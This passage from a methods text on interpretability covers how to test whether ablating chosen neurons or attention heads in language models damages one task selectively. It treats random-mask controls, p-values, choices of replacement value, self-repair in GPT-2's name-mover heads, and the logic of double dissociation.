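Measuring the top-ranked components again on new data removes this inflation. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for single neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris. They measured d′, the separation between two sets of responses in standard deviations. It was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new data, where some neurons scored lower than neurons chosen for made-up concepts. These figures describe how selectively a neuron responds rather than the damage from removing it,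 but the top scores in any ranking of noisy estimates are inflated in the same way.

### From selection to a p-value

1. Divide the target questions into a discovery set and a held-out set before measuring any component.
2. Choose the mask using only the discovery set.
3. Measure target damage (T) and collateral damage (C) on held-out questions, and calculate the score.
4. Draw random masks that match the chosen mask in size and in any other property that could explain the result.
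5. Calculate the same score for each random mask, with the same questions, replacement values, denominators and caps.
6. Report a p-value and an interval.

If k of the B random masks score at least as high as the chosen mask, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Under the null hypothesis, the search picks components no better than a random draw, so the chosen mask is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 masks. This is why the formula includes the chosen mask in the count. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), leaving out the added 1s understates the p-value by about 1/B and can make it exactly zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the random draws differ from one another and from the original.

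With B random masks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 masks and 0.001 for 1,000. This limit matters when researchers test several masks and correct for the number of tests. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) compared 12 ways of finding the attention heads that a vision-language model uses to look at images. With 20 random masks each, the lowest possible corrected p-value would have been 12 × 0.048 = 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 masks for two of the 12 methods, which lowered this minimum to 0.048.

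A single random mask is much less informative than many. In one test, Kadir and Sonntag made 100 heads attend to the part of an image that showed the right answer, then to a wrong part, and scored the difference in the right answer's probability. Individual random sets of heads from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its random sets. Two earlier studies had each relied on one random set.

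In another test, researchers blocked the heads' attention to the image. The scores of the 250 random sets of heads clustered around zero, while the two chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, more than 17 standard deviations higher. The spread of scores from random masks depends heavily on the outcome measure, so researchers have to estimate it again for each experiment.

### The copying heads in GPT-2 small

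Huang's study follows this procedure closely. Each copying prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model must supply the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to choose heads and another 100 to test them. The control was 200 addition questions with numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy was near its ceiling on copying and at its floor on addition, so Huang measured log-probability instead.

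He zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and chose the five whose removal hurt copying most. Three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the held-out prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. He then compared the five with 1,000 random sets of heads from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers. He also repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads.

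| Held-out result (losses in nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying loss, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying loss, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying loss, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| p-value against either control | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Copying loss minus addition loss, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying loss minus addition loss, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
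| p-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The evidence that the heads matter for copying is strong. For GPT-2 small, the 95% interval around 0.412 is 0.353 to 0.474. The evidence for specificity is weak in this model, and it was weaker still (0.056 nats, p = 0.274) in the larger repeat, which used 500 examples per task. Huang had committed to reporting the repeat whatever the outcome.

A difference between two losses can have a wider null distribution than either loss alone. For random heads in GPT-2 small, the middle 90% of copying losses spanned 0.146 nats, while that of the differences spanned 0.293. A difference of 0.139 was therefore within the normal range, although a copying loss that large would have been unusually high.

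The addition control is also poor, even with log-probability. Masking the chosen heads gives an addition loss of 0.273 nats (0.412 − 0.139), but the unmasked model typically gave the right sum a probability of only 0.0006, so the probability was negligible both before and after masking. DistilGPT2 could not add either, so its p-value of 0.001 supports the claim that the heads matter more for copying than for predicting this kind of text, but doesn't show that masking them spares an ability the model has.

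Huang also never masked five heads together. He averaged the effects of single heads, for both the chosen and the random sets, so 1,000 draws took almost no extra computation. This tests whether the chosen heads are individually important, but not whether other heads compensate when all five are missing, or whether masking all five does more damage than their separate effects suggest.

The code that Huang started from had an error that random masks would not have exposed, because it would have distorted them too. The code overwrote part of the heads' mixed output instead of one head's own output. The effects it assigned to individual heads correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and its top five heads included none of the correct top five. On DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. Huang tests the code directly by checking that the ablation zeroes the requested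 head's values and leaves the others unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output.

### What the random masks should match

Each property that the random masks share with the chosen mask rules out one simpler explanation of the result.

| Property matched | Explanation tested |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Any mask of this size would do the same |
| Layer | Any components at this depth would do the same |
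| Component type | Any components of this kind would do the same |
| Activity level | Any equally active components would do the same |
| Total damage | Any equally destructive mask would look as selective |

Matching by layer matters most when the chosen components are near the input. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tested how OLMo 1B, a small language model, continues sequences such as the days of the week. Ablating five chosen heads, all in the first layer, reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Ablating five random heads from the same layer reduced it by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the heads' location. However, a layer-matched control is a weak test of specialisation in a layer where removing almost any heads severely reduces accuracy, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the chosen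 heads therefore could not have done much more measurable damage than the random ones.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that masking a small group of "keystone" neurons makes a language model collapse. It compares this with masking the same number of random neurons within each type of weight matrix, in both the attention and MLP blocks. The random masks did far less damage. The paper also tests neurons with unusually large weights, since these might matter regardless of what they compute.

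A search that chooses neurons by their activity needs a control for activity. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that classify speakers as cognitively impaired or healthy from audio of them describing a picture. They selected MLP neurons that were active more often for one verdict than for the other, and each mask contained 0.5% of the neurons. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing the neurons in one mask changed 88% of the correct "healthy" verdicts to "impaired", compared with 16% for random masks of the same size and layers. Seven of the 24 masks across five models passed the test against such random masks.

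For eight of the strongest masks, they also drew 20 sets of neurons that matched the mask in how often and how strongly they were active. These sets had much more varied effects than ordinary random masks. One mask in MiniCPM-o-4.5 shifted the log-odds of an "impaired" verdict by −2.63. Ordinary random masks shifted them by no more than 0.17 on average, but the activity-matched sets averaged −0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Zhao and colleagues used a t-test that allows for the small number of random masks:

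t = (x − ȳ) / (s × √(1 + 1/K))

Here x is the chosen mask's effect, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random masks' effects, and K is the number of random masks. The result is −1.99 / (0.86 × 1.025) = −2.26, which gives a p-value of about 0.035. Six of the eight masks passed against this stricter control. For one of the other two, in Qwen3-Omni-30B, the activity-matched sets shifted the verdict further than the mask did, and in the opposite direction.

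The t-test can give p-values below 1 / (K + 1), but it assumes that the random masks' effects are roughly normally distributed. Zhao and colleagues also warn that activity-matched sets retain some of the difference between the two verdicts. If the match is too close, the experimenter is comparing a mask with near copies of itself and can miss a real effect.

Total damage is the hardest property to match, but probably the most relevant to selectivity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict brain activity in people listening to a story. Zeroing about 1% of the parameters, chosen for their importance across three languages, reduced prediction accuracy by 60%. It also raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. As a control,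 they zeroed the same number of random parameters, but this leaves open whether any mask that damaged the model as badly would have reduced prediction accuracy as much. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing masks that do equal damage to language modelling.

One way to build such a control is to add random components until its T + C equals that of the chosen mask. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* similarly increases the number of random neurons to find out how many cause a comparable collapse. The random masks may then be much larger than the chosen one, so a size-matched control is worth reporting as well. Kadir and Sonntag tried a rougher version with masks they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads. None scored more than about a fifth as much as the chosen heads.

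### When random heads do more harm

A random control is also informative when the chosen mask has no effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Some researchers interpret its attention patterns as a map of which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones. The study measured how well the model still predicted which genes would respond when another gene was suppressed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

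| Heads zeroed | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Zeroing random heads did lower the score, so the test could detect damage. Zeroing the top-ranked heads changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as zeroing random heads did, so the ablation had worked. The ranking therefore probably does not identify heads that the predictions need.

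The stronger claim, that random heads matter more than "regulatory" ones, is less secure. The difference is only 0.006 for 20 heads, and the reported p-value (below 10⁻⁸) seems to reflect variation among the 280 suppressed genes, not among many random sets of heads. Zhao and colleagues show how such tests can mislead. When they compared random masks with one another item by item, 75–95% of the masks differed significantly. The models are deterministic, so any two masks have slightly different effects, and a test over enough items will detect the difference. Showing that a mask is special requires comparing it with many other masks.

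*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a similar reversal for whole layers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing targeted layers raised average perplexity less than removing the same number of random layers. However, the average for six random layers was unstable because some of the five draws included critical early layers. A few very harmful draws can dominate a mean, so the median and the chosen mask's rank among the random masks are safer summaries.

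*Calibrated concept profiles* had the same difficulty with neurons. Because the distribution for random sets had a long tail, it counted how many of 16 programming constructs lost more from ablating their own neurons than from ablating the average random set, rather than measuring losses in standard deviations of the random sets. At the end of pretraining, 14 did (p = 0.002). If the long tail consists of very damaging sets, this test is conservative, since most random sets would fall below their own average. However, it treats the constructs as independent, although they share many neurons.

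### Testing the interaction

When there are two tasks and a mask for each, an interaction test asks whether each mask harms its own task more than the other, on balance. Wu and colleagues applied it to neurons selected for Chinese and English in 17 models. If D(a, b) is the rise in loss on language b under the mask for language a, then

interaction = [D(Chinese, Chinese) − D(Chinese, English)] + [D(English, English) − D(English, Chinese)]

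Each bracket is the selectivity of one mask. The interaction was significantly positive in all 17 models, but both masks were significantly selective in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese mask had a selectivity of 8.8 and the English mask −4.2, so the interaction was positive (4.6) even though the English mask did more harm to Chinese than to English.

This does not invalidate the interaction test, because the test cancels out differences in how fragile the tasks are. The Llama figures would arise if each mask did 2.3 units of extra harm to its own language and Chinese lost 6.5 more than English under either mask. A positive interaction therefore supports the claim that some components are language-specific, but the claim that removing the English components leaves Chinese intact requires the second bracket to be positive on its own.

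The result for individual languages also depends on how the neurons are chosen. Wu and colleagues first ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the loss, and found significant selectivity for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. When they instead ranked neurons by activity in nine of the models, they found significant selectivity for each language in seven.

They computed the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. They resampled 44 test sentences per language to get an interval for each bracket, then combined the widths as the square root of the sum of their squares. This assumes the errors are independent, but both brackets use the same sentences. A Chinese sentence that is easily disrupted by any mask raises the first bracket and lowers the second,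 so the errors partly cancel. Computing the whole formula on each resample would probably give a narrower interval.

### Intervals for combined scores

The same reasoning applies to T and C, because their errors are often correlated, for example when both are measured on the same images or recordings. If each has a standard error of 0.05 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of T − C is 0.032. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.071.

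It is safest to resample both drops together. In each bootstrap round, the experimenter draws a new sample of questions, keeps each question's masked and unmasked results paired, and recalculates T, C and the combined score. If the target and control tasks share questions, both should use the same resampled ones. The middle 95% of the scores from a few thousand rounds forms the 95% interval.

This interval shows how the result might change with different questions, not with different masks. To account for both, Zhao and colleagues use the same resamples of the recordings for the chosen and random masks. Their four strongest masks had a larger effect than any of the 20 random masks in every resample. A weaker mask did so in 91% of resamples on one measure and 77% on another.

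The ratio T/C is unstable when C is small, and it is also biased upwards. Suppose T is 0.50, the true C is 0.02, and the estimate of C is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The ratio will be either 50 or about 17, which averages about 33 instead of the correct 25.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* illustrates both problems with a different ratio, the damage from removing chosen heads divided by the damage from removing random heads. For one group of heads in OLMo 1B, the ratio was effectively infinite with one random draw, because removing the random heads improved accuracy, and 4.8 with ten draws. For another group, in OLMoE 1B-7B, the paper reports a ratio of 34 even with ten draws. Removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing the random sets lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The standard error of that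 average is 1.6 points, so the true average loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3.7 points, and at 3.7 the ratio would be only about 5. The absolute gap of about 17 points is much easier to interpret.

The harmonic mean has a milder bias in the other direction. If retention is 0.90 and the true T is 0.30, the retention F1 is 0.45. If the estimate of T is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50, the F1 is 0.18 or 0.64, for an average of 0.41.

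Setting negative damage to zero biases retention F1 upwards for a mask that does nothing. With a standard error of 0.05 and retention of 1, the average F1 of such masks is about 0.04, and 5% of them score above 0.15. Damage share is worse because it is least reliable when both kinds of damage are small. An inactive random mask with estimates of T = 0.010 and C = 0.001 has a share of 0.91, and could outrank a mask with a large selective effect. The difference T − C has neither problem when calculated without caps, so it is the best of these scores for the significance test, even if a study reports F1 or damage share as its main score.

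## How the masking operation changes the score

Target damage (T) and collateral damage (C) also depend on the value the experimenter substitutes for the masked output. The same mask can look selective with one value and indiscriminate with another. Masking also changes what the rest of the network computes, which can hide much of the target damage.

### Why zeroing can harm every task

Suppose one number in a component's output ranges from 19 to 21 depending on the input. Only the variation around 20 carries information about the input. During training, the later layers always received a value near 20, and their weights adapted to it. Zeroing the output removes a variation of at most 1 in either direction, but it also shifts the value by about 20, which gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Most transformers also rescale the vector at each position by its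 overall size, so removing one large value enlarges all the others. Both effects are unrelated to the component's function, so they can harm performance on any task.

In the invented example below, losing the component's information costs 0.40 on the target and 0.02 on the controls. Zeroing adds 0.30 to both.

| Score | Lost information only | With the extra harm from zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.40 | 0.70 |
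| C | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Damage share | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Retention F1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| T − C | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The extra harm makes the mask look much less selective by damage share, but better by retention F1 because T is higher. The difference in harm between the two tasks stays the same only because the example adds equal harm to both, whereas real tasks differ in how fragile they are.

The choice does not always matter this much. Li and Subramani got similar results with zeros and averages. Zeroing is also not always the most damaging option, since Han and colleagues harmed language tasks more by substituting activity from an altered problem.

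### Mean and resample ablation

Mean ablation would insert 20 in the example above. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this the conservative choice because it leaves a head's average output in place. But an average can be a value the model never produces. If a component outputs 10 on half of the inputs and 30 on the rest, its average of 20 is as unusual an input for later layers as many other values would be.

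The choice of prompts to average over matters particularly for selectivity. An average over addition problems retains a signal for addition, which is harmless on the target task but misleading in a translation prompt, so it can raise C even if the model never uses the component for translation. Averaging over prompts from all the tasks treats T and C more evenly.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it really produces on another input, but the choice of that input can determine which components seem to matter. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied IOI, the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In GPT-2 small, head L5H5 helps detect repeated names. It had the second-largest effect of the model's 144 heads when the replacement came from a prompt with three different names, but fell outside the top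 26 when the replacement came from a prompt with the two names swapped. The swapped prompt also repeats a name, so the replacement probably preserved most of what the head contributes.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X; a), M(X))

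Here M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. The average is over one task's prompts. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

Their argument starts from two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may contradict what other components report. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all choose the replacement without looking at the current input, so they all delete everything the component knew about it. If one of them still does more damage than another, deletion cannot explain the gap. The excess over the optimal constant must therefore come from the replacement value. (Resample ablation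 cannot beat the optimal constant on average, because its damage is an average over many fixed values, none of which does better than the best one.)

For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI, zeroing did 9 times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation about 5.6 times as much, and mean ablation about 3 times as much. The ranking of components also changed with the method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a more careful replacement, the component's output on the same prompt with new names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zeroing.

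The argument is convincing about the excess damage, but the remaining damage does not come only from deletion. Even the best constant may give later layers slightly misleading input. A fitted constant might also compensate for the loss by strengthening another route to the answer, which would make the component look less important than it is.

The best constant depends on the task, which complicates measuring selectivity. A constant fitted to the target minimises T but not C, so it makes the mask look less selective. Fitting a separate constant for each task minimises both, and seems the fairest way to compare how much each task needs the component's information. But T and C are then measured on two differently altered models. A researcher who wants to remove one ability and keep the others needs a single constant, fitted to a mixture of tasks.

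### Ablation as an uncontrolled dose

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common methods on one scale. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. For any value v that replaces such a neuron's activity, they define the dose as

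λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zeroing it gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, which does more than remove the signal and pushes the model towards "false". On the false statement the dose is +3, which strengthens the correct verdict. Replacing the activity with the overall average, say 3, gives a dose of 0 on both. But for another pair, with activities of 3.6 and 3.4, the same average gives doses of −5 and +5. T is then an average over doses that the experimenter didn't set, some of which help the model.

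### The language-network dispute

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by finding regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the output of every layer. A unit here is one number in that output, so masking it affects everything that earlier layers added to that dimension of the residual stream.

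They ranked the units by a t-test comparing responses to sentences and non-words, masked the top 1%, and compared the result with masking three random sets of the same size drawn from the other units. The figures below are averages over ten models. The first column combines three language benchmarks, and the second shows one of them, BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the acceptable sentence in a pair.

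| Units masked | Three benchmarks | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Random 1% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
| Language 1% | 44.8% | 58.7% |

Chance on BLiMP is 50%, so the language mask removed 73% of above-chance performance and the random masks removed 6%. The masked Mistral-7B also generated incoherent text, continuing "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reject the conclusion that these units form a language network. They describe the masking as zeroing, which they say can do harm whatever the units' function. They also note that some outlier neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. In their view, a method that looks for differences in activity is prone to select these neurons, and zeroing them would be disastrous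 for any task.

The second half of this objection is stronger than the first. A t-test divides the difference in activity by its standard error, so large activations alone don't make a unit more likely to be selected. If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, and the difference has a standard error of 0.05, t is 4, and it stays 4 if all the unit's activations are 20 times larger. The selected units could still include outliers, and zeroing even a few could account for much of the damage.

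Some of the results fit this explanation. In Gemma-2B, masking the top 46 units lowered the benchmark average from 69.7% to 45.4%. Masking 184 random units left it at 68.9%, but masking 368 lowered it to 60.3%. This larger drop from random masking could occur if one of the three larger random draws included a few units that the benchmarks depend on heavily, although the averages alone cannot confirm it.

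It is also unclear whether the damage was selective. Hanna and colleagues raise this question about an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which zeroed a "core linguistic region" of a model's parameters, but it applies here too. The three benchmarks all test language, so the experiment measured T without C. AlKhamissi and colleagues did show that the units respond more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, but this preference for certain inputs does not establish causal selectivity. They acknowledge that the masked model cannot perform any task posed in words. Cui and colleagues likewise treat the enormous rise in perplexity under their mask as confirmation that the masked parameters are critical for language, although general breakdown would produce the same rise.

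Three tests on the same units would help settle the dispute.

| Test | If the units serve language | If outliers cause the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero random units with equally large values | Much smaller loss | Similar loss |
| Insert averages instead of zeros | Much of the loss remains | Most of the loss disappears |
| Test tasks without language | Little loss | Severe loss |

The third test addresses selectivity most directly. Hanna and colleagues already have two suitable tasks, arithmetic in symbols and repeating the last of four random tokens. The first test would separate the two explanations of the damage, but a model may have too few outliers to build a matched mask. In that case, one could remove the largest units from the language mask and test the two parts separately. The second test needs an average over both sentences and non-words, because an average over sentences alone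 would preserve the signal that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to select the units. The loss might then disappear even if the units do serve language.

### Later evidence on specialised units

The same method has done poorly outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also contrasted hard with easy arithmetic to find units that support difficult reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking these units lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 48.8% to 39.8%, but masking random units lowered it to 39.4%. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models. Zeroing the most active 1% of units did not lower performance significantly more than zeroing random units. On the mathematics test, zeroing the least active units did more harm. Zeroing units selected for arithmetic also lowered performance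 on tasks about other people's beliefs more than zeroing units selected for those tasks did.

Mask size also affects the comparison with random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating 0.5% of units selected for grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.34% on BLiMP, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units ablated, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the random mask did almost as much damage.

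Hanna and colleagues tested the wider claim with circuits, replacing activity with activity from altered prompts. They compared five grammar and vocabulary tasks with five tasks that require reasoning, facts or tracking a situation. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of tasks within the first group and 0.11 for pairs across groups, which is weak evidence for a single language region. However, circuits could perform other tasks in their own group somewhat better than tasks in the other group.

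The large matrix by Han and colleagues is better evidence for specialisation, because their language masks spared tasks in other domains. They report similar results whether they replace activations with zeros or averages. In text samples, the masked models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. The reasoning tasks were posed in words, so damaging language neurons does not necessarily make every verbal task impossible. But Han and colleagues selected MLP neurons by their estimated causal effect, so their results do not show that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues selected are specific to language.

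### Self-repair in the IOI circuit

Zeroing a component can exaggerate the damage. Damage can also be hidden by self-repair, in which other components change their output in ways that preserve the answer. The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output and eight other heads can take over when those three are masked.

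In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) masked the three name movers. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To measure how much this increase mattered, they masked the name movers again but froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model.

| Intervention | Loss of logit difference | T (share of baseline) |
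|---|---|---|
| Mask three name movers | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Also freeze eight known backup heads | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Also freeze eight heads found by a new search | 1.18 | 0.46 |

Underestimating T can reverse a ranking. If the name movers harmed no control task, their score, T − C, would be 0.11 without freezing and 0.33 with the known backup heads frozen. A shared component that has no backup, with T = 0.60 and C = 0.45, would score 0.15. Without freezing, it would rank above the name movers even though its damage is nearly indiscriminate. Self-repair can also hide collateral damage. Ablating a head that translation normally uses may appear harmless to translation because other heads compensate.

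Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much a head's score can depend on the rest of the model. When they restored the output of one name mover, L9H9, in a run on an altered prompt, the logit difference rose by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. When they replaced its output in a normal run, the difference fell by only 0.29 and the head ranked twelfth. Four backup heads also dropped, from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

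Three of four heads labeled "backup" had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. When the name movers were removed, the effect of another backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 changed from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. Scoring single heads in the intact model cannot reveal these changes.

### Masking components together with their backups

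CoAx, a search method by Gong and colleagues, looks for such changes directly by measuring how much ablating each head alters the model's output, first with the name movers present and then with them removed. It ranks heads by the increase. A backup head should matter much more once the name movers are removed, while an irrelevant head should not matter in either case.

CoAx ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This accuracy depended on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and lay at similar depths. Removing those sets instead reduced the accuracy to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

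An experimenter can then mask the name movers and the backup heads together. In GPT-2 small, this did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Freezing blocks only the backup heads' response, so T still describes the original mask, but joint masking also removes what those heads were already doing. The experimenter is therefore testing a larger mask and must measure C again.

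Gong and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring how far the model's predictions shifted on unrelated text. The shift was 0.09 when they masked the known backup heads along with the name movers, 0.14 when they used the eight heads from CoAx instead, and 0.24 with eight random heads. It rose to 0.47 when they chose the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were masked, whether or not those effects had grown. Adding backup heads to a mask therefore doesn't necessarily make it much less selective, but using a poor method to find them can.

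Interactions between heads also affect the full-ablation denominator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Dividing the first drop by the second gives T = 1.29. Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, although they help it when the circuit is intact.

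### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is not a response to damage. In their true-or-false task, many later components already opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from the main neurons. Weakening that signal also weakened the opposition, which looked like repair. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 acted as these "counterweights" and 16 reinforced the signal instead. A straight line fitted to three doses predicted the effects at other doses between −1 and 1 fairly well.

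This evidence comes mainly from one task, although seven of the ten testable IOI heads in GPT-2 small were also counterweights. If the account holds more widely, the amount of apparent repair depends on the dose, and hence on the replacement value. Zero, mean and resample ablation would then differ both in the harm they add and in how much of the target damage the network offsets. Measuring T and C at several controlled doses would separate these effects better than using any single replacement value.

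## What selective damage shows about where a computation sits

Researchers usually measure selectivity because they want to know where a network carries out a task. If a mask harms task A and spares task B, they often conclude that the masked components compute A. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The mask harms A more than B by more than noise or a random mask would produce.
2. The difference comes from what the components do, and not from A being harder or more fragile than B.
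3. The components carry out A's computation itself, not a step that supports it, such as keeping the prompt's context available or promoting an answer that other components have worked out.
4. The mask contains most of the components that compute A and few others.

Held-out questions and random masks test the first premise. A selectivity score, however high, does not establish the other three.

### Single and double dissociation

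Neuropsychologists have long argued about the second premise, because brain damage raises the same problem. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability much more than another. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, a mask that harms long sums and spares short ones may have removed something that both need.

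A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with reading problems. KT could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Task difficulty alone cannot easily explain both patterns, so many researchers inferred that reading uses one system for stored words and another for spelling rules. Chater and Ganis (1991) point out that some patients can walk but not run, while presumably none can run but not walk. Tasks that differ only in how much they demand of one system should therefore produce only single dissociations.

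Some patterns that look like double dissociations are still compatible with a single system, as this invented damage matrix shows.

| Mask | Damage to arithmetic | Damage to translation |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| M | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| N | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Mask K harms arithmetic more than translation, and mask L does the reverse, but L harms both tasks more than K does. The two masks might therefore remove different amounts of one shared resource, if a small loss is enough to impair arithmetic and a larger loss sharply impairs translation. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Masks M and N show the same reversal, but they are better evidence because M also harms arithmetic more than N does, and N harms translation more than M does. Removing different amounts of one resource could not produce that pattern.

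The interaction test does not rule out a resource artefact. For K and L, the interaction is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, and both masks are selective for their own task. The experimenter also has to check that performance on each task drops most under its own mask.

### Double dissociation without separate modules

Even a clear double dissociation does not show that a network has a separate part for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning and had no separable components. Damage could still impair its pronunciation of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse.

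As Malharin and colleagues describe the results, damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections that clean up the meaning mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, through which a network's activity feeds back into itself, and depended less on the feed-forward connections from the letters. Both sets of connections served both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

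Random damage to either set could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network, with one layer for letters and one for meaning. They trained 10 versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made 10 copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer produced only concrete deficits.

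The first result meets the traditional standard for a double dissociation, which requires only one case in each direction, but this is lenient when there are 100 cases to choose from. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the two tails of a bell curve. Plaut also warns against relying on single cases, because equally large lesions had varied effects. An experimenter who tries many masks and reports the most selective one for each task could likewise be reporting the two tails of a bell curve.

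Bullinaria defends a narrower version of the inference. He and Chater concluded in 1995 that networks without modules produce only single dissociations, provided they are large enough to avoid artefacts. In a very small network, one neuron can act as a module. He thinks Plaut differs from him more in terminology than in conclusion. This view has some support, since the two sets of connections in Plaut's network did partly different work, and Malharin and colleagues describe a similar division of labour in their own network as partial modularity.

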